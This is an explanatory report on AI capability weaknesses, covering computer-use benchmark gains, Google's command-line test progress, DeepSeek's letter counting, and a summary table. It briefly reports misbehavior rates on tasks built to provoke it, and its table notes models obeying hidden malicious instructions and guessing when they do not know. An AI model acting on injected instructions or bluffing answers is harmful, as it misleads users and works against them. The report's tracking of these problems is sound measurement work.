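One lasting weakness is using a computer through its screen. In 2025, METR's time horizons were still far shorter for computer use than for software or mathematics. OpenAI has since made computer use a central aim. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks that gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a screen, the failure rate fell from 23.1% to 7.3%.

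Astra also did less damage. The rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% to 2.4% on internal computer tasks that OpenAI had chosen to provoke misbehavior. These are the company's own measurements, and the OSWorld score still leaves plenty of room for improvement. But models improved at both locating things on the screen and completing whole tasks, which overtraining on a single benchmark wouldn't explain.

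Google made even faster progress on Gemini's weakness at long tasks that require using tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4. Argon, Google's next model above its smaller Flash class, came out a little over seven months later and scored 57%, close to the 59% to 64% of the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Those rivals had already shown that models could do such tasks, so Google's earlier weakness probably had more to do with its training than with the tasks' difficulty.

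Sometimes a weakness disappears without much direct effort. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has only one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts reliably. Its reasoning training focused on other subjects, so the skill seems to have transferred from them.

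| Weakness | Effort | Can a program check it? | State in late 2026 | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing when the answer is unknown | Years of work, with different priorities at different companies | Yes, for questions with known answers | Rates from 4% to 59% among leading models | Less guessing can mean fewer right answers |
| Obeying hidden malicious instructions | Sustained work since about 2022 | Yes, for known attacks | Low success rates in developers' tests, but some new attacks still work | Attackers adapt |
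| Driving without a person | Billions of dollars since 2009 | Yes, but very slowly | Commercial services in some cities | Rare dangers and slow proof of safety |
| Housework by robots | Decades of research, but large investment only recently | Partly | Most basic tasks in one laboratory test | Varied homes and little data about touch |
| Learning on the job | Recent work on notes and memory | Partly, and over months | No good long-term measurement | Fixed weights and slow feedback |
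| Using a computer's screen | Heavy recent investment | Mostly | Much improved, with the best OSWorld 2.0 score at 72.6% | Long tasks with many chances for error |
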